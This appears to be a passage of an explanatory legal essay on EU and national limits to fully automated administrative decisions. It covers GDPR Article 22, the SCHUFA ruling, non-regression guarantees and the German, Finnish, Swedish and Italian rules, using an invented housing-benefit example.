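# Legal limits on fully automated public decisions, and whether they could become a lasting guarantee of human decision-making

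## What is a fully automated public decision, and what is a non-regression guarantee?

When a public authority grants a benefit, refuses a building permit or cancels a residence card, lawyers call the act an individual administrative decision. Officials used to make all these decisions, but software now prepares many and makes some outright. European law limits this automation. The best-known limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. In France, the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews statutes against the constitution, set conditions for administrative algorithms on 12 June 2018. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems in sensitive uses, such as assessing who is eligible for public benefits.

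These rules can all be changed. An explicit guarantee would stop lawmakers from cutting back people's existing rights to a human decision. Whether the rules could become such a guarantee depends partly on what counts as a fully automated decision and partly on what it means to forbid a legislature from weakening rights.

### Who decides

A fully automated decision is a decision about a person in which no human weighs the outcome before it takes effect. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, explains in *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* that a decision may still count as solely automated if a clerk types in the data but the system produces the result by itself. It gives the example of a factory worker whose pay for each shift follows automatically from monitored productivity.

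In decision support, a system scores, ranks or recommends, and an official formally decides. In a human decision, the official reads the file and reaches the outcome, perhaps using a database, but no system proposes the answer. Much of the legal difficulty with decision support lies in determining whether the official's role is more than a formality. Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities issued in February 2018, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's output with no actual influence on the result, but not if the person reviews a recommendation and takes other factors into account. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes and builds on these guidelines.

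Lawyers call that second case meaningful human involvement, and the AEPD breaks it down into things an inspector could check. These include whether reviewers have the authority to change the outcome and the training to judge it, whether the organisation pressures them to agree, and whether they have enough information and time. Time is the easiest to measure. An official who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day has to read about 21 pages a minute, so their involvement is only nominal.

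Both fully automated systems and decision-support systems can cause harm. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that many risks of discrimination are similar for both. But several legal rules depend on the distinction, so it matters which kind a given system is.

### Where the rules come from

How the software reaches its result is separate from whether a human weighs that result. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes. The sharpest division is between the simplest class, hand-coded systems, in which people write the decision rules as code, and the other four, in which the rules are derived from data.

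The benefit-eligibility platforms of several US states, such as Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN, use hand-coded rules. Their failures typically came from coding errors or from policy that was distorted when it was translated into software. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania instead uses a screening tool derived from data, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula that gives each factor a weight. The weights come from historical child-welfare records and were not chosen by legislators. An auditor can read these weights, whereas even experts cannot meaningfully inspect what a deep neural network has learned.

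Fixed rules can be unfair and hard to follow. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone whose recorded unemployment has lasted more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave. Thousands of such rules can interact in ways too complex for anyone to keep track of. Code also moves discretion, an official's freedom to choose between lawful outcomes, to whoever writes the program, who makes the choice in advance for everyone.

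Some systems keep learning while in use. The European Commission calls this "adaptiveness" in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), meaning that the system's behaviour changes after deployment, so the same input may later produce a different result. A system can fall under the AI Act without this feature, but it must be able to infer how to generate its outputs. The Commission excludes software that only executes rules defined solely by people. The boundary is unclear, because the Commission includes expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that human specialists encoded. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition.

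Article 22 of the GDPR has no such threshold. It covers "automated processing" by any technique, so a simple eligibility program can fall outside the AI Act and still make fully automated decisions under the GDPR.

### A housing-benefit example

In an invented case, an agency stops paying a tenant's housing benefit. It could have reached that decision in three ways.

- **Version A.** A program compares the tenant's registered income with a ceiling fixed by law. The income is over the ceiling, so the program stops the payment and sends a letter. No official sees the case.
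- **Version B.** A model trained on past cases gives the tenant a high score for the risk of no longer being entitled. An official sees the score on a screen and confirms the stop.
- **Version C.** A model stops the payment by itself, and it revises its own rules as new cases come in. A tenant in identical circumstances might have kept the benefit six months earlier.

If the tenant in version A asks why, the agency can cite a ceiling and a figure, and the tenant can dispute the figure. In version C, the agency would first have to reconstruct the rules the model used on the day of the decision, which nobody in the agency ever approved.

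Version B is harder to classify. It is formally decision support, and it is also decision support in practice if the official opens the file, notices that the income was a one-off payment and could refuse to confirm. If the official clicks through two hundred scores in a morning, it would probably count as full automation under the 2018 guidelines, even though the software is the same. According to the AEPD's summary of the SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice also found that producing a score automatically can itself be the automated decision, where one organisation passes the score to another that relies on it decisively. An agency that buys its risk scores from an outside supplier therefore cannot assume that an official's signature keeps the decision from counting as fully automated.

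### Which law, and who can change it

How easily a limit on these systems can be removed depends on the type of law that contains it. A national parliament normally passes a statute by simple majority, and a later parliament can repeal it in the same way. France's rules on automated administrative decisions are in such a statute, the data protection law of 1978.

The GDPR and the AI Act are EU regulations. The European Commission's *Types of EU law* explains that a regulation applies directly in every member state without any national law, and EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* sets out the principle that EU law prevails over national law. So the French parliament cannot repeal Article 22 of the GDPR, but the EU's legislature can. The Commission proposes a change, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, adopt it jointly. This usually takes longer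 than passing a national bill, but it is the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. According to the European Parliament, the two institutions agreed every file under this procedure in the 2019–2024 term at first reading or early in the second.

Constitutions are harder to change. Under Article 89 of the French constitution, as reproduced in Legislationline's *Constitution of the French Republic (1958)*, both chambers must pass an amendment in identical terms, and a referendum must then approve it. If the amendment is a government bill, the president can submit it to a joint sitting of parliament instead of a referendum, where it needs three-fifths of the votes cast.

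The EU treaties are even harder to change. EUR-Lex's *Revision of EU treaties* explains that all member states must agree to a revision and ratify it before it takes effect. CVCE's *Hierarchy of norms in European Union law after the Lisbon Treaty* (2012) places the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on the same top level as the treaties. The EU legislature therefore cannot remove a Charter right on its own.

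The order of these ranks is partly disputed. The Court of Justice holds that EU law prevails even over national constitutions, but some constitutional courts accept this only within limits. *Belgian Constitutional Court adopts national identity discourse* analyses a 2016 Belgian judgment that seems to follow the German court's example in setting such limits.

### A rule against going backwards

A non-regression guarantee is a rule that forbids lowering an existing level of legal protection, or allows it only under strict conditions. Its drafter has to decide what it protects, what level of protection courts measure reductions against, and how strongly it binds later lawmakers.

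Belgium has a non-regression guarantee, and a recent case about old cars shows how it works. Brussels is a low-emission zone, and a 2022 decree set a timetable for excluding polluting vehicles. Older diesel and petrol cars were to be banned from 1 January 2025. On 21 March 2025 the Brussels legislature retroactively postponed that phase by two years. Several associations and residents challenged the postponement in the constitutional court, which suspended it in September and annulled it on 11 December 2025.

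The Cour constitutionnelle protected the right to health and to a healthy environment under Article 23 of the Belgian constitution. In its press release, *Communiqué de presse arrêt 174/2025* (2025), the court reads that article as containing a "standstill" duty, under which the legislature may not, without reasonable justification, significantly reduce the protection that existing legislation offers.

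The reference level was in dispute. The Brussels government argued that it was only keeping things as they were, since the new phase had not yet been put into practice. The court rejected this argument at the suspension stage, according to *No U-turn on LEZ* (PwC Legal, 2025). It took the most recent duly adopted rule as the reference level, whether or not that rule had been applied.

A standstill duty still lets the legislature rewrite or repeal the old rules, and even lower protection, if it can justify doing so. The Brussels government defended its measure by citing the situation of poorer households and certain trades. The court found no proof that these people mostly owned the oldest vehicles. It also noted that exemptions and day passes already existed, and that poorer households are among the most vulnerable to dirty air. The court might well have accepted a targeted measure supported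 by better evidence.

In its 2021 *Repubblika* judgment, the Court of Justice held that member states may not reduce their protection of the rule of law, especially judicial independence. A 2021 commentary on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog describes this as a blanket prohibition that covers even national constitutional provisions. This is stricter than the Belgian duty, but it is directed at national rules, and a reduction by the EU legislature itself would be a separate question.

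The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) already includes a non-regression clause, Article 26, titled "Non-regression and more favourable provisions". One of the directive's aims is human oversight of algorithmic management, but it covers people who work through digital platforms, not people dealing with a public authority.

### A right without a guarantee

Suppose a national statute requires an official to decide every withdrawal of housing benefit. The tenant in version C sues and wins. The following year, parliament deletes the provision to save money. The next tenant to lose the benefit this way has no case, and unless a higher law forbids the deletion, parliament has acted lawfully. The first tenant had a right to a human decision, but neither tenant had a guarantee that the right would last.

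Adding a non-regression clause to the same statute would not help much, because a majority that repeals the right can repeal the clause too. The guarantee has to be beyond the power of the lawmakers it is meant to restrain, or at least harder for them to change than an ordinary statute.

The choice of reference level can also leave a guarantee with little effect. If the clause protects the law as it stood in a year when version A was already lawful, version A stays lawful. Under version B, officials who once studied each file may gradually come to confirm every score. The statute would be unchanged, so a court that compares legal texts would find no reduction. Looking at the adopted rule and ignoring practice helped the claimants in Brussels, but here it would hide the loss of human judgment.

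### Why some researchers want one

The usual reasons for wanting a human decision concern the person affected, who may need to explain something or have a mistake corrected. Some AI researchers add a reason that concerns the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve human interests partly because voters can remove them and partly because they cannot function without people. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Officials apply the law with some judgment of their own, and members of the security forces can question or refuse orders.

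Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would loosen this dependence and that governments would have good reasons to let it happen. Automated administration could be cheaper and more consistent, and a system under firm control would not take bribes or challenge its superiors on grounds of conscience. They accept that government might seem to improve for a while, but they worry that each replacement also removes someone who could have objected, eventually leaving citizens with formal rights but little influence over what the state does. They compare this with countries where the government lives on oil revenue, needs its citizens' taxes less, and so has less reason to listen to them.

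This is a theoretical argument. Nobody has observed a state that runs without officials, and the oil analogy is more about money than about administration. The check is also less consistent than the theory requires. An official who applies a fixed income ceiling has hardly any room to object, and officials with wide discretion have sometimes used it badly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this type, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption.

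Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among the possible remedies, but they expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that restricts itself alone may fall behind others that do not. An individual right may also not be enough to prevent the danger they describe. If the danger lies in a state that no longer needs its officials, protection depends on how many decisions officials make across the whole administration. Tenants could keep the right to demand a human decision, yet officials would make few decisions if hardly anyone used it.

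## What does Article 22 of the GDPR forbid a public authority to do?

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing expressly includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation.

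The other three paragraphs qualify the first. Paragraph 2 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Paragraph 3 sets out safeguards for the contract and consent exceptions. Paragraph 4 limits the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, in decisions made under these exceptions.

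Article 22 applies to a benefits agency's use of a system only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, that all three conditions must hold. If they do, the agency needs an exception and has to provide the safeguards that go with it.

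### The 1995 rule behind it

EU law has restricted automated decisions since the 1990s. Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, the data protection law that the GDPR replaced, obliged member states to give people a right similar to the one in Article 22. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) reports that France insisted on the provision, which followed its own earlier data protection law. Because a directive leaves states some freedom in how they carry it out, national rules differed. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland introduced a general prohibition, the United Kingdom let people object, and Italy prohibited some automated decisions and let people object to others.

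The directive applied only to processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, such as their creditworthiness or conduct. Article 22 omits this phrase, but recital 71, a non-binding passage in the GDPR's preamble that helps explain the article, still refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects". Legal scholars disagree about whether the old limit survives. If it does, a program that only compares a tenant's income with a ceiling might fall outside Article 22, because it arguably evaluates nothing about the tenant.

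### When a score is already a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the SCHUFA case depended on what the word covers. SCHUFA is a German company that tells banks and other clients how likely a consumer is to pay. It predicts a person's behaviour from the past behaviour of a group with comparable characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

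The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be the decision. The CJEU answered that it can, if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that the bank almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low.

The judges gave two main reasons. They read "decision" broadly, partly because recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure". They also wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and she could not get one from the bank because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

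The ruling's reach is less certain. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about how banks behave. The CJEU did not set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German judges still had to establish whether the scores played a determining role, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's other requirements.

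The CJEU's argument about a gap in legal protection concerned three parties: the consumer, the company that calculates the score and the bank that uses it. That argument is much weaker when a public agency scores its own claimants, because the agency has the information they would need. But the agency could still avoid Article 22 by calling a score preparatory even though the score determines the outcome, and the judges also wanted to prevent that. Davis and Schwemer, in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, would go further and read "decision" to include recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular outcome for someone. Article 22 could then cover much of what agencies now call decision support.

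### How much human involvement is enough

In SCHUFA, the judges dealt with the second condition in one paragraph, since everyone agreed that the scoring was profiling. Because they treated the score as the decision, they did not need to ask what the bank's employees did with it.

Where an official takes part, the main guidance is still the regulators' guidelines of February 2018, under which token involvement does not count. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the national authorities, endorsed them that May, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Under the guidelines, the organisation should also record in its data protection impact assessment how much humans are involved and at what stage. An inspector can then compare the record with what officials actually do.

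In 2020, Austria's Federal Administrative Court had to decide whether a public system that assessed jobseekers' employment prospects was legal. Thouvenin and colleagues report that the court classified the system as decision support, so the decisions were not fully automated and Article 22(1) did not apply. That ruling came three years before SCHUFA. A court hearing a similar case today would have reason to ask how strongly the officials drew on the assessment, as well as whether they formally made the decision.

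### Which effects count

An individual decision by a public authority will usually meet the third condition, because it normally changes someone's legal position. The 2018 guidelines list granting or denying housing benefit, refusing entry to a country and denying citizenship as examples of legal effects. Decisions about access to health services or a university place may be similarly significant even if they change no legal right.

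The wording of Article 22 is not limited to unfavourable decisions. An agency that automatically grants a benefit therefore also needs to rely on one of the article's exceptions, although the recipient is unlikely to complain.

It is harder to tell whether Article 22 covers steps that come before a decision. A program that picks claims for a fraud check does not change anyone's entitlement. But if the agency freezes the payment during a check that lasts for months, a tenant may fall behind on rent. The criteria in the guidelines include whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, have a prolonged impact or lead to exclusion, and a long freeze could do all three.

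### A prohibition, or a right to object?

Paragraph 1 is worded as a "right", and for years lawyers disagreed about what kind of right it was. Some thought an authority could automate its decisions as long as it exempted people who objected. Others thought automated decisions were unlawful unless an exception applied, whether or not anyone objected.

Suppose an agency uses a program to stop housing benefit for 10,000 tenants, no law authorises it to decide this way, and 50 of them object. If Article 22 is a right to object, the agency owes those 50 a human decision and has not breached the article in the other 9,950 cases. If it is a prohibition, all 10,000 decisions are unlawful. The difference matters most to tenants who do not know that a program decided their case, or who cannot face a dispute with the agency that pays their rent.

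Thouvenin and colleagues, who wrote before SCHUFA, favoured reading Article 22 as a right to object. The French, German, Italian and Spanish versions also refer to a right, and the article is in a chapter called "Rights of the data subject". They also relied on the duty to inform people about automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1)". They argued that if paragraph 1 prohibits such decisions, the GDPR requires organisations to announce something they may not do. One could reply that the duty is meant for decisions that an exception allows, but they thought it should then refer to paragraph 2.

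The best argument for reading Article 22 as a prohibition comes from its consent exception. If people only had a right to object, anyone happy with an automated decision could choose not to object, and nobody would need their consent. Thouvenin and colleagues conceded that this argument was powerful. Most scholars already accepted the prohibition view, as did one Austrian and two Dutch courts, though none of these courts explained why. One of the Dutch cases concerned SyRI, a government instrument for detecting benefit and tax fraud.

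The CJEU settled in SCHUFA that paragraph 1 of Article 22 is "a prohibition in principle", which an organisation can infringe even if no individual has invoked it. The judges relied on paragraph 2 and recital 71, which they read as listing the only cases in which the decisions covered by paragraph 1 are lawful. They did not discuss the argument about the duty to inform. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommends keeping the prohibition as the CJEU clarified it.

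Under a prohibition, a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint, although complaints came first in the largest recent case. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL's Dutch counterpart led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the CNIL announced that the Dutch authority had fined Uber €824,990,000.

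Uber's system suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud, and suspended or permanently closed them over low customer ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn money through the platform. The Dutch authority classed these as automated decisions because of what the CNIL calls the "complete absence of human intervention". The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that the incidents date from 2018 to 2022, that the fine also covers Uber's failure to give drivers enough information, and that Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

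The fine shows that a regulator will enforce Article 22 as a prohibition, at great expense to the company. But it came about six years after the complaint, in a case against a private company where the authority found no human involvement. It gives little indication of how regulators would treat a public office where an official confirms every score.

### Authorisation by law

The contract and consent exceptions rarely help a public authority. A tenant, for example, receives housing benefit under a statute, not a contract, and consent means little if the alternative is to go without the money. Public authorities must therefore usually rely on paragraph 2(b), which allows EU or national law to authorise automated decisions if the same law lays down "suitable measures" to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Article 22 thus mainly forbids a public authority to automate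 decisions about individuals without legal authorisation.

The right to obtain human intervention is in paragraph 3, along with the rights to express a point of view and to contest the decision, but that paragraph mentions only the contract and consent exceptions. On a literal reading, a parliament could therefore authorise automated decisions on benefits and provide some other safeguard, such as a yearly audit, instead of human intervention. Recital 71 supports the opposite reading, in which human intervention should be available "in any case", but a recital cannot create an obligation by itself.

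In SCHUFA, the CJEU relied on the recital to hold that suitable measures under paragraph 2(b) must include at least the same three rights: to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision. The organisation must also use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, keep the risk of errors low, correct inaccurate data, keep the data secure and prevent discrimination.

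The ruling is important for public administration, although the judges wrote it to guide a German court in a dispute about credit scores. They did not say how soon a human must review a decision or whether a benefit continues in the meantime. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds.

Even with all these safeguards, the system may decide a case before a human sees it. The person affected has a right to human intervention but has to ask for it. Once a law authorises the system, the prohibition therefore no longer protects people who never complain. A tenant who does not respond to the letter may never have a human look at the case, unless the law goes beyond the minimum and, for instance, sends every refusal to an official.

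The authorising law must also comply with the rest of the GDPR. The CJEU held that a state may not use paragraph 2(b) to permit profiling that breaches the general rules on data processing, which include accuracy and collecting no more data than necessary. The law must also cover the specific automated practice in question. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German statute on credit scoring did, because it regulated how companies use scores and not how they produce them. Similarly, a statute that requires an agency to take risk scores into account might not authorise it to use them to determine its decisions.

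Deciding on benefits for illness or disability usually requires health data. Paragraph 4 allows an automated decision to use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. That law must be proportionate and contain specific safeguards. Under Recital 71, automated decisions of this kind should also not concern a child, which could complicate an automated system for children's benefits.

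Legislatures can also restrict Article 22 through Article 23 of the GDPR, which lets EU or national law limit the rights in Articles 12 to 22 to protect certain listed interests, such as the rights and freedoms of others. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of fundamental rights. A law that removed human intervention altogether would have to meet the same conditions.

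### The right to an explanation

Someone who does not know why the agency stopped a payment can hardly contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR therefore require organisations to tell people about automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 also lets people request this information. It was unclear what the information had to include until the CJEU decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) in February 2025.

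An Austrian mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the rating. The company went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, concluded that the company had already done enough. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested that she was creditworthy after all.

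CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that produce the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU agreed that CK had a right to an explanation, but took a different view of what it must contain. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed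 the result. The company would also have to explain why the rating that lost her the contract differed from the one it had shown her.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit that claim to the competent authority or court rather than refuse to answer, as Rijo explains. A public agency that buys a scoring system could face the same issue if its supplier wants to keep the model secret.

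This kind of explanation helps a tenant find a wrong figure or understand which change would restore the benefit. It is less useful for detecting discrimination, which usually shows only when someone compares many cases. The GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions that Article 22 covers, so an agency that can show its officials really decide may avoid both the prohibition and the duty to explain the system's logic.

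### What Article 22 leaves out

The largest gap in Article 22 is that it does not cover decision support. An agency may score every claimant and decide which scores an official sees first, as long as the official weighs the outcome. The rest of the GDPR still applies to the data.

Article 22 also does not cover general policy choices, because it concerns decisions about a particular person. If a ministry used a model to set the income ceiling for housing benefit or to choose which local offices to close, thousands of tenants might be affected, but none would be the subject of a decision. Article 22 therefore covers the use of code to apply the ceiling to one tenant but not the use of a model to choose the ceiling, even though that choice matters to far more people.

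The GDPR protects natural persons and their personal data. If a program refuses a large company's building permit application using only data about the site and the company, Article 22 does not help the company. A homeowner who applies to the same office for a permit to build a home extension could invoke it.

Police and criminal justice authorities follow a separate law, Directive (EU) 2016/680. Thouvenin and colleagues quote its Article 11, which explicitly requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law with appropriate safeguards authorises the decision. Article 22 does not require the legal effect to be adverse. Because this is a directive, the details depend on national law. A tenant suspected of a false benefits claim may therefore come under Article 22 while the benefits agency reviews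 the payment, and under the national rules implementing Article 11 once the police investigate a crime.

### The housing-benefit example again

In version A, a program compares the tenant's income with a statutory ceiling and stops the payment. This is a decision that removes a legal entitlement without an official taking part, so the agency needs a law that authorises it to decide automatically. The statute that fixes the ceiling is not enough if it doesn't specify who or what applies it. Article 22(1) does not require a decision to evaluate personal aspects, and the 2018 guidelines list the denial of housing benefit without adding that condition. This counts against any argument by the agency that the article does not cover a comparison of two numbers. Version A is lawful if a suitable law exists and the tenant can have a human review the result. The explanation is also simple because it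 consists of two figures.

Whether Article 22 forbids Version B, where an official confirms a risk score, depends on facts that only an inspection could establish. The hard case is an official who reads each file properly and still agrees with the score 98 times out of 100. In SCHUFA, a similar pattern among banks helped to show that the score was decisive. But a high rate of agreement can also mean that the scores are good, and an inspector could not tell from the rate alone which explanation is right. The inspector would learn more from the two cases in which the official disagreed, and from testing whether officials notice errors planted in the files.

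In version C, where the model keeps changing its own rules, an authorising law could in principle permit the decision too, since Article 22 covers any technique. But the safeguards are much harder to provide. To explain the procedure it applied, the agency would have to preserve every version of the model. It would also have to limit errors and discrimination in a system whose behaviour may have changed since the last test.

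## When do national laws let a machine decide alone?

Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR lets EU or national law authorise fully automated decisions, so whether a program may stop a tenant's housing benefit by itself depends largely on the country. Germany, Finland, Sweden and Italy have general rules on automated decisions in public administration. These rules differ most on whether a program may make discretionary decisions, and on whether a person must take part in every case or only when someone asks.

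### Germany's test of discretion

According to Ludwigs and Velling, Germany introduced section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act on 1 January 2017, through a law that modernised tax procedure. Under the section, as given in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

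In German law, discretion is an authority's freedom to choose what to do once a case meets the legal conditions. If a statute provides that an office "may" waive the repayment of a benefit, a program may not make that choice alone. A margin of assessment applies earlier, when the authority judges whether the case meets the conditions. German courts usually review that judgment in full, but in a few areas, such as the grading of examinations, they leave it largely to the authority.

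Section 35a allows a fully automated decision only where another provision authorises it. One such provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, allows the regional broadcasters to issue notices for the German broadcasting fee fully automatically. Like Section 35a, it excludes decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment.

The section does not give anyone a right to human involvement. People who receive an automated notice must rely on other law for that, including the minimum safeguards that the EU's Court of Justice set out in SCHUFA. The section also does not distinguish between techniques, so "automatic means" can include a model trained on past cases as well as a program with hand-written rules.

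Taxes and social benefits have their own procedural codes. A legal study from the publisher Duncker & Humblot compares all three codes and argues that an authority may in principle automate a decision even where it has some latitude, unless special circumstances of the individual case might matter. For example, an office that always charges the same late fee, although the law would let it charge less, loses little by letting a program charge it. The wording of section 35a goes against this reading, but the study identifies a weakness in the German test, since legal latitude is a poor guide to whether anyone needs to look at the file.

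### Finland's test of individual assessment

Finland's legislation addresses that question more directly. Its parliament passed the rules on 23 February 2023, and they took effect on 1 May. Under Eduskunta's *Riksdagens svar RSv 303/2022 rd*, an authority may decide a matter automatically if the matter involves no circumstances that require case-by-case assessment, or if an official has already assessed any such circumstances.

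The Finnish and German tests can give different results. For example, a tenant's benefit may depend on whether she and her flatmate share a household. The law allows only one correct answer, so a German authority might have neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. But someone still has to find out how the two live, which looks like the individual assessment that Finland reserves for a person. An official could decide whether they share a household and leave the program to calculate the payment.

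Finnish law also requires automated decisions to follow "processing rules", which the statute defines as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance. A model that derives its own rules from past cases does not fit this definition. Hirvonen (2023), a Finnish legal researcher, therefore describes the legislation as limited to rule-based automation. The transport and communications agency Traficom says that it does not use learning AI in its automated decisions, and that an official takes over any matter that needs further investigation.

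Finland guarantees human review after an automated decision is made. A natural person must be able to request a free review of the entire decision from the authority that made it or from another authority under the same data controller. The authority may not decide that request automatically. This right does not apply when the system grants what someone asked for and the claim affects no other party. Finland thus avoids paying officials to re-examine approvals that nobody disputes, while a tenant who loses a benefit can still have a person look at the case.

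This right is useful only to people who know that a program decided their case. The decision must therefore disclose that it was automated and indicate where to find the authority's "deployment decision", which sets out the legal grounds for using the system. Finnish law also requires authorities to publish these documents online. Authorities must record how the procedure avoids discrimination, investigates a matter sufficiently and gives reasons. For at least five years after each decision, they must be able to show which rules the system applied and at what stages a person took part. They must also name people responsible for quality, and public employees who carry out these tasks can face criminal liability for misconduct in office.

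Some of the permitted decisions matter a great deal to the people concerned. Varma's *Automated decision-making* reports that the pension insurer decides applications for old-age pensions automatically. At the Legal Register Centre, a matter that fails the conditions for automation goes to a human, according to Oikeusrekisterikeskus' *Automated decision-making*. The same package of laws requires a lawyer to decide land registrations that are extensive, unclear or otherwise difficult, and requires public chatbots to offer users a way to reach a person at the authority.

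These safeguards apply only to decisions that end a matter without a person's review and approval. The patent and registration office, PRH, distinguishes such decisions from those that its system drafts and an officer verifies and finalises. If an officer approved a draft without reading it, the case could still fall entirely outside the Finnish rules, at least formally. A model that only chooses which claims to investigate would also fall outside them, because it does not end any matter.

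### Sweden's general permission

Sweden adopted its current Administrative Procedure Act before Finland adopted its rules, and the Act sets far fewer conditions on automated decisions. The Act, published in Svensk författningssamling as *Förvaltningslag* (2017), was issued on 28 September 2017 and took effect on 1 July 2018. Under section 28, one official may make a decision alone, several may make it together, or the authority may make it automatically.

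The Swedish provision allows agencies to automate nearly all decisions, including discretionary ones, without a separate law for each kind, and it creates no right to a human decision-maker. A German benefits office, by contrast, needs a provision that opens its particular decisions to automation. Swedish agencies still have other duties, including those under the Act's general rules on good administration, so they could not lawfully hand a difficult discretionary decision to a program that ignores relevant facts. That limit concerns the quality of the decision and does not require a person to make it.

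Section 28 also lacks the right to human intervention that EU law requires in an authorising law after the SCHUFA judgment, so a Swedish authority has to find that safeguard elsewhere. A right to appeal to a court might not be enough, because Article 22(3) of the GDPR refers to human intervention by the organisation responsible for the processing.

Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions at the social insurance, tax and transport agencies and surveyed 14 authorities, 13 of which replied. Its report uses three criteria for basic legal certainty: the system treats like cases alike, its decisions are foreseeable, and the authority documents them to the same standard as manual decisions. None of these criteria requires a person to take part in the decision. A program that wrongly stopped every tenant's benefit for the same reason could meet all three if the authority kept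 good records.

### Two Italian judgments in 2019

Italian courts had to develop limits on automated decisions before the legislature provided any general ones. Only the later of two 2019 judgments by the country's highest administrative court is authority against relying exclusively on an algorithm, although people often cite the two together for that point.

The first, the Consiglio di Stato's *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent., (ud. 06/12/2018) 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), concerned upper-secondary teachers whom the education ministry had hired under a national recruitment plan. An algorithm assigned them to lower-secondary schools in distant provinces, to teach subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, lower-ranked colleagues received the posts these teachers had wanted. The teachers complained that nobody could tell them how the algorithm worked and that no official had considered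 their individual situations.

The claimants won because the procedure was opaque and its results irrational. The judges did not object to the absence of an official. For large numbers of standardised applications, with objective data and no discretion, they thought the law should encourage a procedure that leads directly to the final decision, because it saves time and removes the risk of a negligent or dishonest official. They described the absence of human intervention in such work as a proper expression of Article 97 of the Italian constitution, which requires good administration.

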